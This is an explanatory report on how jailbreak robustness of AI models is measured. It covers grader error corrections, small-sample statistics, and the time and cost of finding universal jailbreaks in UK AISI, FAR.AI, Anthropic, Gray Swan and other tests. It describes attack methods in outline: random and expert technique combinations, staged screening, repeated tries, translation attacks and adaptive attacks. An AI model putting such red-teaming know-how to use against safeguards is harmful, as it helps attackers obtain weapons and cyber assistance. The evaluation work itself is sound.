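Attack success rates also depend on a grader, usually another model, that makes mistakes. Let a be the true success rate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of true successes that the grader counts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Rearranging gives an estimate of the true rate:

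a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The grader that Timm and colleagues checked against human labels missed 23.6% of the successes, so its TPR is 76.4%. Its FPR is 2.3%. For this grader, the formula converts a measured success rate of 5% to a true rate of about 3.6%, and a measured rate of 50% to about 64%.

A measured rate of 1% is lower than this grader's errors alone should produce, since it should count 2.3% of attacks as successes even if all of them failed. The formula then gives a negative number. Either chance kept the count low or the grader made fewer errors in this test than in the validation. Either way, the measurement can't distinguish a true rate of 1% from zero.

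*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how grader errors push low rates up and high rates down. With Timm and colleagues' figures, the two effects cancel at a true rate of about 9%. Uncorrected results therefore tend to make strong safeguards look a little worse than they are and weak ones look better.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes using the same formula in reverse to set a pass mark. If the true success rate must not exceed 1%, the rate measured by this grader must not exceed 2.3% plus 74.1% of 1%, or about 3.0%.

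These corrections are only as good as the validation behind them. Timm and colleagues did theirs carefully. Five of their red-teamers labelled the 600 answers, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of them, with good agreement. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 answers on which the grader and the human disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and sided with the grader on 18. Because they rechecked only disagreements, this step could raise the grader's measured accuracy but not lower it, and it could not reveal answers that the grader and the first human had both mislabelled.

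The researchers also stratified the sample, fixing the mix in advance instead of drawing all the answers at random. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they took 400 answers, balanced between those the grader had called jailbreaks and those it hadn't. As a result, 41% of all 600 answers were true jailbreaks, far more than a test of a strong safeguard would produce. The grader's 89% agreement with the human labels applies only to that mix. The balancing also overrepresented answers the grader had flagged, rightly or wrongly. In a test where the grader flags few answers, it might therefore count less than 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and miss more than 23.6% of successful ones.

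The other 200 answers were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The grader wrongly counted two of them as jailbreaks. None of the 200 was a true jailbreak, so the validation gives no direct evidence of how many jailbreaks the grader misses on the best-defended models.

The 2.3% is itself uncertain because it comes from 8 errors in 354 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 4.4%. If we put those limits into the formula, the true rate behind a measured 5% could be from 0.8% to 5.2%. The error rate also varied by subject. The grader wrongly counted 7.6% of failures as jailbreaks in chemistry and none in cyber, while in biology it missed a third of the true jailbreaks.

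Such differences are a particular problem when testers compare models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. But its errors are mostly failed attacks counted as successes for one model and successes counted as failures for the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite published results in which the choice of grader reversed a ranking. A rule-based grader put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a grader based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%.

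Sometimes graders disagree because they apply different criteria. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models, two of them from 2023, and graded the results in several ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a grader that only looked for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% according to a model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. In 31 of 50 answers that the researchers checked by hand, the model had only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

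*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that, when used as graders, dedicated classifiers tend to flag too many answers as successful jailbreaks, while general-purpose language models tend to flag too few. For classifiers, it suggests multiplying the measured success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are actual successes. In its data, this lowers the rate by about 16%. The correction doesn't account for missed successes, so it would further lower a language model's count, which already tends to be too low.

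Repeated tries make grader errors much more serious. If a goal counts as broken whenever the grader flags any answer, each extra try is another chance for a mistake, so a grader that looks accurate on single answers can be useless for a test with many tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader that wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks would count about 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 tries at each, even if no attack had worked. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be.

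Their own experiment with repetition shows how much graders can differ. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat at an ordinary level of randomness. With one try per request, none of their three graders counted any successes. With 100 tries, the grader that looked for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and the model that scored specificity and convincingness on 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and counted a success on about 42%, by a standard the team calls subjective. Repetition did seem to get real help from this old model, but on far fewer requests than the refusal-phrase grader counted.

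*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that an attack based on many repeated tries would have ranked first without a correction for precision, but had the lowest success rate after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first, since a single flagged answer may well be a mistake.

### Small samples and zero successes

Even with a perfect grader, a test covers only a sample of possible attempts. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of the attempts in a test. With 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the block rate runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%. With 1,000 attempts, it runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The lower ends matter most for safety, since the true miss rate could be over 5% given the smaller test's result and nearly 2% given the larger one's.

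If no attempt succeeds, the measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance is at least 5% when p is no more than about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 attempts all fail, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

This limit applies only if the grader detects every successful attempt. If it misses 23.6% of them, as Timm and colleagues' grader did, the limit rises to about 3.9/n, or 1.3% for 300 attempts.

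The rule of three also assumes that the attempts are independent, but near-duplicates are not. If 300 attempts are 30 variations on each of ten techniques, and the variations mostly succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from ten attempts. Under the rule of three, the success rate could then be as high as 30%. Timm and colleagues correct for a similar problem when they estimate the cost of a jailbreak. They measure how many building blocks each pair of jailbreaks shares, and count ten variants of one idea as little more than one jailbreak. Repeating goals causes the same problem, since a thousand attempts at eight questions still test only eight questions.

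The limit covers only attacks like those in the sample. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations of techniques on Claude Fable 5, so the rule of three implies that at most about 0.3% of combinations drawn the same way would be universal by their standard. That figure doesn't limit the chance that a skilled attacker will find one, because skilled attackers choose their techniques deliberately and may invent new ones. More random attempts with no universal jailbreak would lower the 0.3% limit, but it still wouldn't cover new kinds of attack.

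### The resilience gap

A low attack success rate may only mean that the model refuses most harmful requests anyway. MLCommons, an industry association that produces AI benchmarks, tries to isolate the jailbreak's effect with a measure called the resilience gap. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of safe answers to ordinary harmful prompts minus the share when the same prompts come with a jailbreak, with the same grader used for both.

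They tested 39 unnamed text models with public weights. The models gave safe answers 79.9% of the time on 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of harm. Under attack, this fell by 19.8 percentage points to 60.1%, and all 39 models did worse.

The gap measures how much a jailbreak changes a model's behaviour, so it can be small because the model already gave many unsafe answers before the attack. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the twelve categories, at 6.4 points, but it also had the lowest rates of safe answers, at 59.3% before the attack and 52.9% under it. Readers therefore need both rates to interpret the gap.

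Part of the gap may also come from grader errors. In a validation on 921 items, to which the researchers had applied the jailbreak techniques, the grader marked 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. At those rates, it would have marked at least 29.7% of the answers to ordinary prompts as unsafe, even if every answer had been safe. It marked 20.1%, so it must have wrongly marked safe answers as unsafe less often on ordinary prompts than in the validation. If a jailbreak in the prompt makes that error more likely, some of the 19.8-point gap comes from grader errors rather than from more unsafe answers.

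Goel and colleagues accept that their grader isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, and MLCommons labels this version a draft. They also note that the result depends heavily on which attacks they include. The average gives every attack equal weight, so adding weak ones shrinks the gap. They don't offer the score as a measure of risk, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### Facts needed beside a block rate

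Nguyen and colleagues list what researchers should record when they publish attack success rates. Most of it applies to block rates too, although a block rate for a classifier also needs the threshold and the false positives that come with it. A reader needs to know:

- **The count.** Whether the percentage refers to attempts or goals, and the two numbers behind it, such as 990 of 1,000.
- **The system.** The version of the model, which layers were on, whether this was the deployed configuration, and the date of the test.
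- **What happened to the rest.** How many of the attempts that the safeguard didn't stop ended in a refusal, a useless answer or harmful help.
- **The success criterion.** What an answer had to contain to count as harmful help, including any cut-off score.
- **The goals.** How many there were, in which domains, who chose them, and how often the model complied without a jailbreak.
- **The attacks.** How many distinct techniques the testers used, whether the attacks were static or adaptive, and whether the developer had already trained the safeguard against them. Anthropic's "over 99%" for Fable 5, for example, refers to a single technique.
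- **The attackers.** Their skill, time and access, and whether they risked losing their accounts.
- **The tries.** How many each goal received, when the testers stopped, how they combined the results, and how the plain request did with the same number of tries.
- **The grader.** Its error rates on answers from the same model and domain, and whether anyone checked them for the whole procedure, including repeated tries.
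- **The cost to ordinary users.** The classifier's threshold during the test and the share of harmless requests it blocked at that threshold.
- **The uncertainty.** A confidence interval that allows for near-duplicate attacks and a small number of goals.

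## How much time and money does it take to break current safeguards?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading AI systems, Model A and Model B, released six months apart. Expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for each one that got it to help with biological misuse. The jailbreak for Model A took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough, while the one for Model B took over seven hours and a new, complex attack. Despite this difference in effort, the attack success rates were similar. With the jailbreaks, Model A complied with 98% of the harmful requests and Model B with 89%.

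Cases like this are why testers increasingly report how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Once an attacker has one, most requests succeed, whether it took minutes or months to find.

Some developers now set goals for how long their safeguards should withstand attack. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it expects its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it doesn't expect them to be perfect. The company plans to update the classifiers quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Under this plan, a safeguard that experts can break in a week is still useful, as long as the developer notices and fixes each break before many people can use it.

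### What the measure assumes about the attacker

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", although his own team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on it. One reason is that some people get more done in an hour than others. An expert spent the seven hours on Model B, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The expert's team had also been attacking models for about two years, and the seven hours presumably don't include that experience.

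The time and money it takes to break a safeguard show how hard it is for the first person who does it. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum needs hardly any time, so these figures are a good guide to everyone else only if jailbreaks stay secret or stop working soon after they spread.

Published times also depend on luck, because they often come from a single success. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every hour, one success after seven hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time anywhere from about two hours to over 270. Experts learn as they go, so this range probably overstates the uncertainty, but the difference between five hours and seven still means little.

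The time also depends on when the testers stop. A team that stops once the model answers most questions will finish sooner than one that needs it to carry out a whole cyberattack. Government testers often have extra access and freedom from account bans, which also affect the time.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is about 40-fold and comes from comparing two unnamed systems, released between 2024 and 2025, in one of the most heavily defended domains. The UK AI Security Institute links the progress to extra layers of safeguards, including new refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. By December 2025, the institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

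In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of the final system of Cunningham and colleagues. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. If we again assume a constant chance of success per hour, the rule of three gives an average of at least about 570 hours per universal jailbreak. This can't be compared directly with the seven hours for Model B, because the 1,700 hours are a total for many people of varying skill. A hundred people who each try for 17 hours may all give up at the point where one expert would start to make progress.

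In February 2026, UK AISI researchers published an automated adaptive attack that needs only black-box access to a model.

UK AISI's next result on a named model was less encouraging for defenders. In spring 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before these updates, and there is no equivalent figure for the version that users got.

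Accounts of the institute's work on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 differ on whether it found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one. The institute's own statement, which Anthropic printed in the system card, doesn't use the word "universal". It describes two stages:

- Within a few hours, red-teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws.
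- After about two more days, they had extended it to agents. It sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it didn't reliably produce complete long tasks.

The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. UK AISI's jailbreak didn't yet meet that definition because it still failed on long tasks. It might have met a looser definition for single questions, but we can't tell because the statement gives no success rate. UK AISI was still changing the attack at launch and thought it might yet succeed on long tasks.

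| Target | Domain | Expert effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Complied with 98% of requests |
| Model B, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Complied with 89% of requests |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Worked on all requests supplied, including agent tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours | Answered single questions |
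| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | About 2 more days | Completed some steps of agent tasks |

UK AISI warns in its statement against concluding from the times in the table that Fable 5 was several times harder to break than GPT-5.5. The testing window was short, and the team used part of it to build tools because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The institute therefore doesn't regard the time as a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness, or as comparable with its tests of other models.

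Other outside testers also had trouble with these safeguards, though most of them attacked an older model instead, Claude Opus 4.8, with very similar protection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had found a way to make an earlier version exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, and needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but none worked on other tasks. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed. A third, ALICE, found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but couldn't get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks.

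The public part of Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 also used a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, so its result is only indirect evidence about Fable 5. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours, or roughly 36 seconds per attempt. Two attempts produced jailbreaks, each for a single, simpler task that also has legitimate uses. In the private part, participants attacked Fable 5 itself and had no success, but they made only 2,000 submissions. Unlike real attackers, neither group could automate its attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

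In Anthropic's internal red-teaming, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is good evidence of progress from one Anthropic model to the next. It is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a skilled person, who could invent approaches that the automated attacker doesn't try.

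For newer OpenAI models, the published figures measure the developer's effort instead of the attacker's. OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million if an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour. To estimate an attacker's cost, we'd need to know how many jailbreaks OpenAI found and how quickly.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. It bases this on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. It also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. This check is useful but doesn't show how long it would take to find a new jailbreak.

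Comparing versions is even harder when a developer changes what it blocks. Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's system card. If a red team needed three days to break each version, it might have been working towards a different goal each time.

### FAR.AI's price list

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues ran the same static attacks on four leading models in July 2026 and calculated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each.

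The 1,000 random and 500 expert-built combinations use 67 known techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online communities. Over 100 million combinations are possible. The two sets of goals contain 360 requests in total, 72 in each of five domains, so a jailbreak must succeed on at least 54 of the 72 requests in one domain to meet the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

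Trying every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. Timm and colleagues saved most of this cost by screening the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each attack on 8 goals per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other goals per domain, again requiring success on half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 goals and applied the 75% threshold.

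The early stages have a low bar so that they rarely reject a good attack by chance. An attack that works on exactly 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, if we ignore grader errors. If no attack passes on a model, the screen needs only 60,000 attempts.

On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations and 231 of the expert's were universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's were. None were universal in any domain on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

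Timm and colleagues spent an average of $58 on random search for each universal jailbreak they found for Grok 4.5, and $278 for each one they found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, this implies a total of about $3,700, or $3.70 per combination. About one combination in 16 was universal.

The calculation assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations blindly. Someone without the tools would first have to build them, which could easily cost more than $58. But an attacker with the expert's judgement would hardly have to search, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, describes the dollar figure as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

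Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tests combinations in random order, drops any that fail a quick check on 8 requests, and retests each of the others on about 100 requests, stopping when a combination passes. The estimate discounts near-duplicates and gives less weight to jailbreaks that barely reach the threshold.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
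|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The two methods give different results for Grok's weakest domain. Cyber is the cheapest to jailbreak by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded. The costs also depend heavily on how the attacker works. Without the quick check, the typical cost rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. The order of the models is much more reliable than the dollar amounts, because in every variation that Timm and colleagues tried, Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and the other two models cost more than both.

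The quality of the answers an attacker gets for the money is less certain. FAR.AI's grader checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct, and jailbreaks can make a model less accurate. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave cites one study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, and newer work in which the loss almost disappears on the most capable models. He concludes that developers shouldn't count on jailbroken models giving bad answers.

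FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop every known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably getting dangerous help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that any major developer could meet the standard with publicly described methods that competitors already use. They regard failure as proof that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, but don't think passing proves the model is secure.

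### From "none found" to $14,200

Testers found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a cost per jailbreak can't be calculated from the spending. Timm and colleagues instead give a lower bound of about $14,200 for finding one. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of such combinations are universal, so an attacker who tests them in random order would need to try at least about 330, on average, to find one that is. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the bound.

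The result is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal, an attacker would have about a one in four chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost.

The bound also depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of the model's safeguards. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 bound in biology, where the search also found no combination that worked on them. Ten times as many failed combinations would raise the bound to about $142,000, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

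The $14,200 bound also seems too high for an attacker who uses the quick check. Timm and colleagues give the same amount for an attacker who runs the full test of 103 requests on every combination, but on a strong model almost every combination would fail the quick check after 8 requests. By their own formula, the bound for the quick check would be closer to $1,100, so the published bound seems to assume a full test of nearly every combination. This doesn't affect the finding that the search succeeded on two models and failed on the other two, but it weakens FAR.AI's claim that the cost varies by more than a hundredfold.

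The larger limitation is that the search left out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 among its 1,500 combinations, although UK AISI's experts had earlier found one in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, their time would have cost $3,000. OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. But the experts could also change their attack after each failure, which FAR.AI's search couldn't do.

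*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attacks. Static attempts to disguise a request almost always failed, and most successes came from adaptive attacks. A bound based on static attacks is therefore least informative for the strongest models, which block most of them.

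The leaderboard also did not test agents. Each attack was a message to a chatbot, sometimes with prepared follow-ups, and the grader scored the written answers. This omission matters most for cyber, where an attacker may want the model to break into a network and not just explain how. Agents give attackers more ways to influence the model, but a jailbreak also has to keep working over many steps, which UK AISI's attack on Fable 5 had trouble doing. Leaving agents out could therefore have made the models look either easier or harder to jailbreak than they are.

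For a determined expert, Gleave's estimate on The Cognitive Revolution is in time instead of money: weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

### Differences between domains, providers and types of access

The same model can be easy to break in one domain and hard in another. Davies gives an example in which a universal jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Similarly, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found universal jailbreaks on both models in all four of the other domains.

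Biology is better protected partly because AI developers started there. Gleave says their voluntary commitments focused on biology and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for real products. Dangerous biology is also easier to separate from harmless work. In chemistry, international conventions publish the names of the weapons agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses. Cyber is harder still, because writing malicious software can look much like ordinary programming, and programmers are among the developers' most valuable customers.

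A strong result in biology shouldn't reassure anyone about cyber or explosives. The largest improvement in the government record was in biology, where the time needed to break safeguards rose from 10 minutes to seven hours.

The time needed also varies by provider. For the same category of biological misuse, UK AISI took about 30 minutes to break the safeguards on one company's recent model and about 5 hours on another's. Davies attributes such gaps mainly to how much each company has invested in defences. FAR.AI's experience suggests that companies also disagree about what is worth fixing. According to Gleave, one developer treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another said the same kind of finding was "not on our roadmap".

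Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the weakest protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about 20 minutes to break one, compared with 5 hours for a well-defended closed model. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Developers could remove dangerous material from the training data, leaving less for a jailbreak to extract. AISI reports early evidence that this works, but it's unclear how precisely developers can target the removal.

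### Are more capable models harder to break?

More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks from the 2025 agent competition. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' resistance to these attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The data come from attacks on agents across many kinds of harmful request, so they don't measure how well the newest classifiers protect against weapons requests. But other evidence also suggests that greater capability isn't enough to prevent jailbreaks. When SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks in biology fell from 10 to zero, but in the other four domains FAR.AI found about as many as before or more. Greater capability can also help an attacker if the model can interpret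 a disguised request that a weaker monitoring model can't.

Targeted investment seems to matter more. The developers of the two models that resisted FAR.AI's search had each spent more than a year improving layered safeguards. Gleave had mostly believed for a decade that attackers would keep the advantage. Because of this work, he now thinks defenders can win in the long term when the harmful task needs long, detailed help from the model, since the attacker has to keep the model cooperating without triggering any monitor. He is less optimistic about requests that also have legitimate uses.

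Davies was more cautious in December 2025. He said that in two years of testing, his team had responded to every improvement in safeguards with a more sophisticated attack, and that he expected this to continue. The two views can both be right if attacks remain possible but take too much time or money for most people. Evidence from 2026 suggests this is the case for the best-defended models, although the six hours it took to break GPT-5.5's safeguards isn't much of an obstacle to a skilled team.

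An attacker refused by Fable 5 can also try Grok 4.5 or an open-weight model, so strong safeguards on one product prevent harm only if the alternatives are less capable. The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on the most capable models still give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by using those models' abilities to strengthen their defences. That time is limited, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and eventually someone will release one without good safeguards.

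## Why do tests of the same models disagree?

Two success rates for the same model can be very different and both be correct. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked a model from the Chinese company Moonshot for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used one fixed jailbreak. The model and the testers were the same, so the jailbreak explains the difference.

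The tests usually differ in several ways at once. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Four months later, the testing firm Gray Swan published rates of 2.9% to 6.2% for biological weapons on three new models. We need to know what each tester counted to tell whether such results conflict.

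### What counts as one attempt

Gray Swan's figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how new models do on the company's own safety benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold up when an attacker wants help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations, and the result is the chance of a "break", meaning a successful attack, within one attempt. By early December 2026, the company had results for 54 models on each benchmark. The newest were:

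| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 on Astra and 11 on Neon for an even chance of at least one biological break, but real attempts aren't independent.

The number of turns explains only part of the gap between Cisco's result and Gray Swan's. With five independent tries at Neon's rate, at least one would succeed about 27% of the time, far below Cisco's 88%. Turns in a conversation build on each other, so five turns may work better than five separate tries. But Cisco's 88% is a maximum, presumably for the weakest model or the most effective attack, and Cisco tested in July, before any of Gray Swan's three models came out. The two results are compatible, and neither can be used to correct the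 other.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. A common problem with public benchmarks is that a developer can train a model on the exact prompts and raise its score without making the model harder to attack in general. But when the items are private, outsiders can't check whether the requests are really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked a public set and found questions about dating apps in it.

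The attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions. In the latest one, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, a success rate of 2.8%. Each message a participant sends counts as an attempt. If 19 messages fail and the twentieth works, the success rate is 5%, even though the attacker got what they wanted.

The results look different when counted by person instead of by message. Of the participants, 1,179 (26%) managed at least one break, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A skilled participant could therefore succeed repeatedly, even though most participants never did.

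The competition's lowest rate was 0.3%, for GPT-6.1 Terra, while GPT-6.2 Astra had rates of 1.4% and 2.9% on the benchmarks. These figures don't show that OpenAI's newer model is easier to break, because the tests measured different things. The competition rate is a share of messages, which people wrote while adapting to the model they were attacking. The benchmark rates are for prepared attacks on a fixed set of requests, where a whole conversation presumably counts as one attempt.

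Comparisons between models on the same benchmark are more reliable. Neon's chemical rate is about four times Astra's on the same items, and its biological rate is about twice Astra's. But Astra and Sol differ by only 0.4 percentage points in biology. Gray Swan would need about 14,000 independent attempts on each model to be reasonably sure that a difference that small isn't due to chance.

Even the larger differences apply only to attacks like the ones in the benchmark. Attacks developed against earlier models may miss weaknesses that a determined attacker would find in a new one. The hijacking competition of Dziemian and colleagues was consistent with this, since attacks that worked on a weak model mostly failed on the strongest.

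### Refusals and useful answers in one score

A model that refused every request would have a perfect block rate, and nobody could use it. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tries to account for this in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026 and covering 56 models. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, the score combines two rates:

- the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses
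- the compliance rate, which is the share of harmless requests about the same kinds of harm that the model answers

The index takes a weighted mean of the two, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted twice as much, for example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, and so would a model that refuses 88% and answers 92%. The first lets through 1% of harmful requests and the second 12%, a twelvefold difference that the combined score does not show. The score is sensible for a business choosing a chatbot, but someone who wants to know how much harmful help gets out needs the refusal rate on its own.

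The score draws on five evaluations. Artificial Analysis adapted four from public benchmarks and developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refuses almost every direct request but complies under a simple attack, could score well on any evaluation that doesn't use attacks. The adversarial result is therefore more informative about jailbreaks than the overall score, though it covers only common techniques. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

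The choice of harms also affects the score. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as offensive hacking, child safety, self-harm and weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, which require judgement, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. People can agree more easily on how a model should respond to clear-cut requests, but models can probably recognise those requests more easily too. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle the borderline requests that cause developers the most trouble in chemistry and cyber. Artificial Analysis chose the harms with advice from industry partners and developed the underlying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which release their own models.

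Open and closed models are also tested in different configurations. Artificial Analysis sends requests for closed models to the developer's API, the interface through which programs use a model. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers, because an attacker could do the same. This is a fair way to estimate what an attacker would face but a poor way to compare refusal training, because classifiers may block some requests to the closed models but none to the open ones.

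Artificial Analysis usefully distinguishes blocks by the API from refusals by the model itself. The two look the same in a refusal rate, but they depend on different safeguards. A developer can adjust the classifier behind an API block within hours, or lift it for approved customers, and a copy of the model running elsewhere may not have it. Refusal training stays with the model wherever it runs, though people can remove it from open-weight models.

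Suppose two systems each stop 98 of 100 harmful requests. In the first, the model refuses all 98. In the second, a classifier in the API blocks 60 before the model can answer, and the model refuses the other 38. We can't tell how the second model would do without the classifier, because it might have refused all 60 blocked requests or none of them. A tester would have to switch the classifier off to find out, and an ordinary customer can't do that.

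### One plan or 325 answers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took a very different approach. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got information for a feasible attack from all four. GAO's report on these tests, *Artificial Intelligence*, became public on 18 November 2026. In the same week, Gray Swan published attack success rates below 7% for new models from two of the same developers.

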